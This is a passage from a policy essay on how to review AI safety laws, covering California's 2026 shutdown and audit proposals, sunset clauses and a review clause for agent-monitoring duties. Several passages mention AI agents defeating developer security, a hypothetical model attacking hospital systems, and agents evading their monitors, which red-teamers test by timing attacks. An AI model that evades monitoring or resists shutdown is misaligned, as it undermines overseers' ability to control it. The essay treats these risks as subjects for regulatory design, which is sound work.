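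HSE deliberately kept its review of the older rules light. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) explains that the rules by then covered only inland waters such as estuaries, where there were no oil or gas installations. A large study of rules that applied to nobody would have wasted money. But the 2005 rules had governed the whole industry for nine years, and their first statutory review came 14 years after they took effect. HSE recommended keeping the rules in case drilling began in an estuary.

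That review did have one useful before-and-after comparison. Over 25 years, a typical production platform would have needed 16 safety case submissions under the 1992 rules but only six under the 2005 rules. This was good evidence that HSE had cut paperwork, one of its aims. HSE also hoped that inspectors would use the time saved to make platforms safer, but a count of submissions can't show whether they did.

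Review clauses for AI laws could easily repeat both problems. In 2030 a state could survey developers, auditors and its own officials and find that nearly everyone approved of the law. It might also be reviewing duties that nobody still followed, because developers had changed how they built models or legislators had passed a newer law.

### California's recommendations of November 2026

California has started to reconsider SB 53 without waiting for the law's scheduled reviews. Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for stricter rules on 18 November, six weeks before the first yearly reports were due. They came from an expert group he had set up after alarming events. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) opens by mentioning agents that defeated their developers' security and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI.

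According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. This would make evaluation easier because an inspector could check every company against the same standards.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further proposals, under which the state would license auditors and could revoke a licence if an auditor lost its independence or lacked technical skill. The state would also consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that companies no longer chose who examined them. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies. His claim is credible because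 it reflects badly on his own field. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat also suggests that taking the choice of auditor away from companies can make audits more honest.

California's proposal would require auditors to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Turkey's Anadolu Agency. If every auditor used the same tests, officials could compare companies and track each one over time. Developers would also disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Officials could then see whether AI was doing more of that work. Outsiders now learn about this trend mostly from what companies choose to publish.

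Another recommendation would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut down a model in an emergency. If they did this in regular drills, the state could use the results as a leading indicator. It could measure the time from the shutdown order until the last copy of the model stopped running, and results from 2027 and 2030 would be largely comparable even if every model had changed.

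A real shutdown would be harder to evaluate because, if no disaster followed, the shutdown might have prevented one or there might never have been a danger. Officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect at once, although the developer could challenge it in court. The Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate each order and identify lessons. Its investigators could restart a copy of the model in an isolated simulation of the same situation. If the copy attacked a hospital's computers in 6 of 20 runs, the order would look justified. If it did nothing harmful in 20 runs, the danger might still have been real, since by the rule of three that result is consistent with a risk of up to about 15 percent per run.

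None of this is law yet. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported on 2 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the 85-page report, and that Newsom planned to order agencies to prepare for them. He preferred a special session, because laws passed in one can take effect immediately. KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) reported that Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, thought a December session unlikely. Lawmakers meet briefly on 7 December and then adjourn until 4 January, when Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Becerra has said he will build on the report.

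A law that takes effect immediately leaves no time to measure what companies were doing before it. Legislators who think a catastrophe is close will reasonably accept having no such baseline. They could also bring the shutdown power into force at once and delay the routine standards for six months while inspectors collect one. The preparations that Newsom wants agencies to make could include collecting the baseline, although inspectors would need the companies' cooperation until a law gave them access.

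### The case for and against sunset clauses

Legislators can ignore a review, but a law with a sunset clause expires unless they renew it. Supporters argue that this is the only reliable way to make busy legislators reconsider an old law. The argument is stronger for AI laws than for most others, because a threshold that covers the most dangerous models in 2026 may cover the wrong ones in 2030. A time limit can also persuade legislators to accept a law they would otherwise oppose.

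Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 is one of the few AI laws with a sunset clause. It mainly governs when businesses must tell customers that they are dealing with generative AI, so it has little to do with catastrophes. It was due to expire in May 2025, but legislators extended it to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty in the same session. The deadline gave them a reason to revisit the law, though they had only about a year's experience with it.

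Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a federal proposal, the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have overridden state AI rules for three years. States could have regulated again once the ban expired. If such a ban had started in 2027 and covered the Illinois audits, it would have delayed the evidence those audits are supposed to produce.

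Critics of sunset clauses worry that legislators will treat a period without a catastrophe as proof that the law is unnecessary. Opponents could make that argument in a renewal debate, and supporters could credit the law for the same record, but a few years without a catastrophe are very weak evidence for either claim because catastrophes are rare.

The federal ban on assault weapons shows that a law can expire before its effects are clear, even when a study is mandatory. Congress passed the ban in 1994 for ten years and ordered an evaluation. But the ban let people keep the weapons and large magazines they already owned, so any effect was bound to be gradual. In 2004 the criminologist Christopher Koper reported to the Justice Department that it was too early to judge definitively how the ban had affected gun crime, and that the effect of renewing it might be too small to measure reliably.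 Congress let the ban expire that September.

Security regulation at American chemical plants is a closer parallel to frontier AI regulation, because it was meant to prevent terrorist attacks that are rare but could kill many people. In 2006 Congress authorised a federal programme of security standards and inspections for high-risk plants, with a time limit that it later extended several times. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office recommended that officials measure how much the programme had reduced plants' vulnerability. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 for another extension in July 2023, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the programme lapsed. Inspectors lost their power to enter the plants, so officials lost their best way of finding out whether security was getting worse.

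Renewal also gives companies another chance to lobby. A developer that opposed the law only needs to delay the renewal vote until the law expires, whereas repealing a permanent law requires winning a vote. But companies could lobby just as hard to renew a law that burdens their smaller rivals.

Sunset clauses matter most when a legislature is deadlocked. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that a law is useful and a 30 percent chance that legislators will fail to act by the deadline, whether or not the law is useful. Assume they choose correctly when they do act.

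- With a sunset clause, the chance of losing a useful law is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 percent.
- Without one, the chance of keeping a useless law is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent.

A sunset would be the better choice here only if keeping a useless law did more than 2.3 times as much damage as losing a useful one. That is unlikely for a law that mainly requires reports, since keeping a useless one mostly creates extra paperwork. It is more plausible for a strict cap on using AI to design AI, which could hold back medicine and other research if the danger turned out to be small. Legislators could therefore let a cap expire but make the reporting duties permanent. If the cap lapsed, officials would learn from the reports what developers did next.

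The EU uses the opposite default for some details of its Act. The Commission's power to adjust the computing threshold for the largest models lasts five years and renews automatically for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. Automatic renewal protects the rules from deadlock, but it doesn't force anyone to examine them closely.

### A review clause that could find failure

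The British surveys had no agreed result that would have counted as failure. A useful review clause would set one before anyone had seen the data. For a law that makes developers monitor their AI agents, it could work like this:

1. Before the duty starts, independent inspectors examine 60 deployments drawn at random from a complete list, and record how many have a serious deficiency in their monitoring. They repeat this every year with the same checklist.
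2. The law names two further indicators: how long hired experts need to get an agent past its monitors, and how many planted defects the auditors find. If officials change a test, they run the old and new versions side by side for a year.
3. Approved outside researchers can see the unredacted results. Officials have 60 days to remove details that would help an attacker, and the researchers can then publish.
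4. The law has failed its review if more than 30 percent of deployments still have a serious deficiency after three years.
5. Somebody other than the enforcement agency publishes the result. The agency must reply within 90 days, and the legislature must then vote on whether to keep, change or repeal the duty.

Suppose 40 percent of deployments have deficiencies at baseline and legislators hope to halve that share. Inspectors check 60 deployments, and the law fails its review if they find deficiencies in more than 30 percent. If the true share falls to 20 percent, the law has about a 2 percent chance of wrongly failing. If the share stays at 40 percent, it has about a 7 percent chance of wrongly passing. Both errors would be more likely in practice, because deployments at the same company tend to share faults. Even without that problem, a law that had no effect would pass about a quarter of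 the time if inspectors checked only 20 deployments.

The threshold for failure would be partly arbitrary, since a result of 31 percent would hardly differ from one of 29 percent. But legislators would have to argue about the number before they knew which side it would help. They would also need to measure the baseline before companies started preparing for the law.

The EU's Digital Services Act provides a precedent for outside access by letting approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms to study their risks. AI companies would reasonably worry about leaks, since a list of weaknesses in a developer's monitoring could help a hacker. But most evaluators would need inspection results and dated records, not model weights, and could read these on a secure computer at the regulator's office.

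A law that fails its review should not end automatically, because the right response depends on why it failed. If developers ignored the duty, the state needs better enforcement. If they obeyed it and the monitoring was still poor, the duty is badly designed, and repealing or rewriting it would make sense. The monitoring might also have improved while the agents became better at evading it, which would be a reason for stricter rules. The inspections and the timed attacks together would help to distinguish between these explanations.

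Three years is also too long to wait if the technology changes suddenly. The clause could bring the review forward after a serious incident, or when independent testers find that a new model can get past monitoring that stopped earlier models. California's experience in 2026 suggests that politicians will reconsider the law at such moments anyway, and an early review would give them the latest inspection results.
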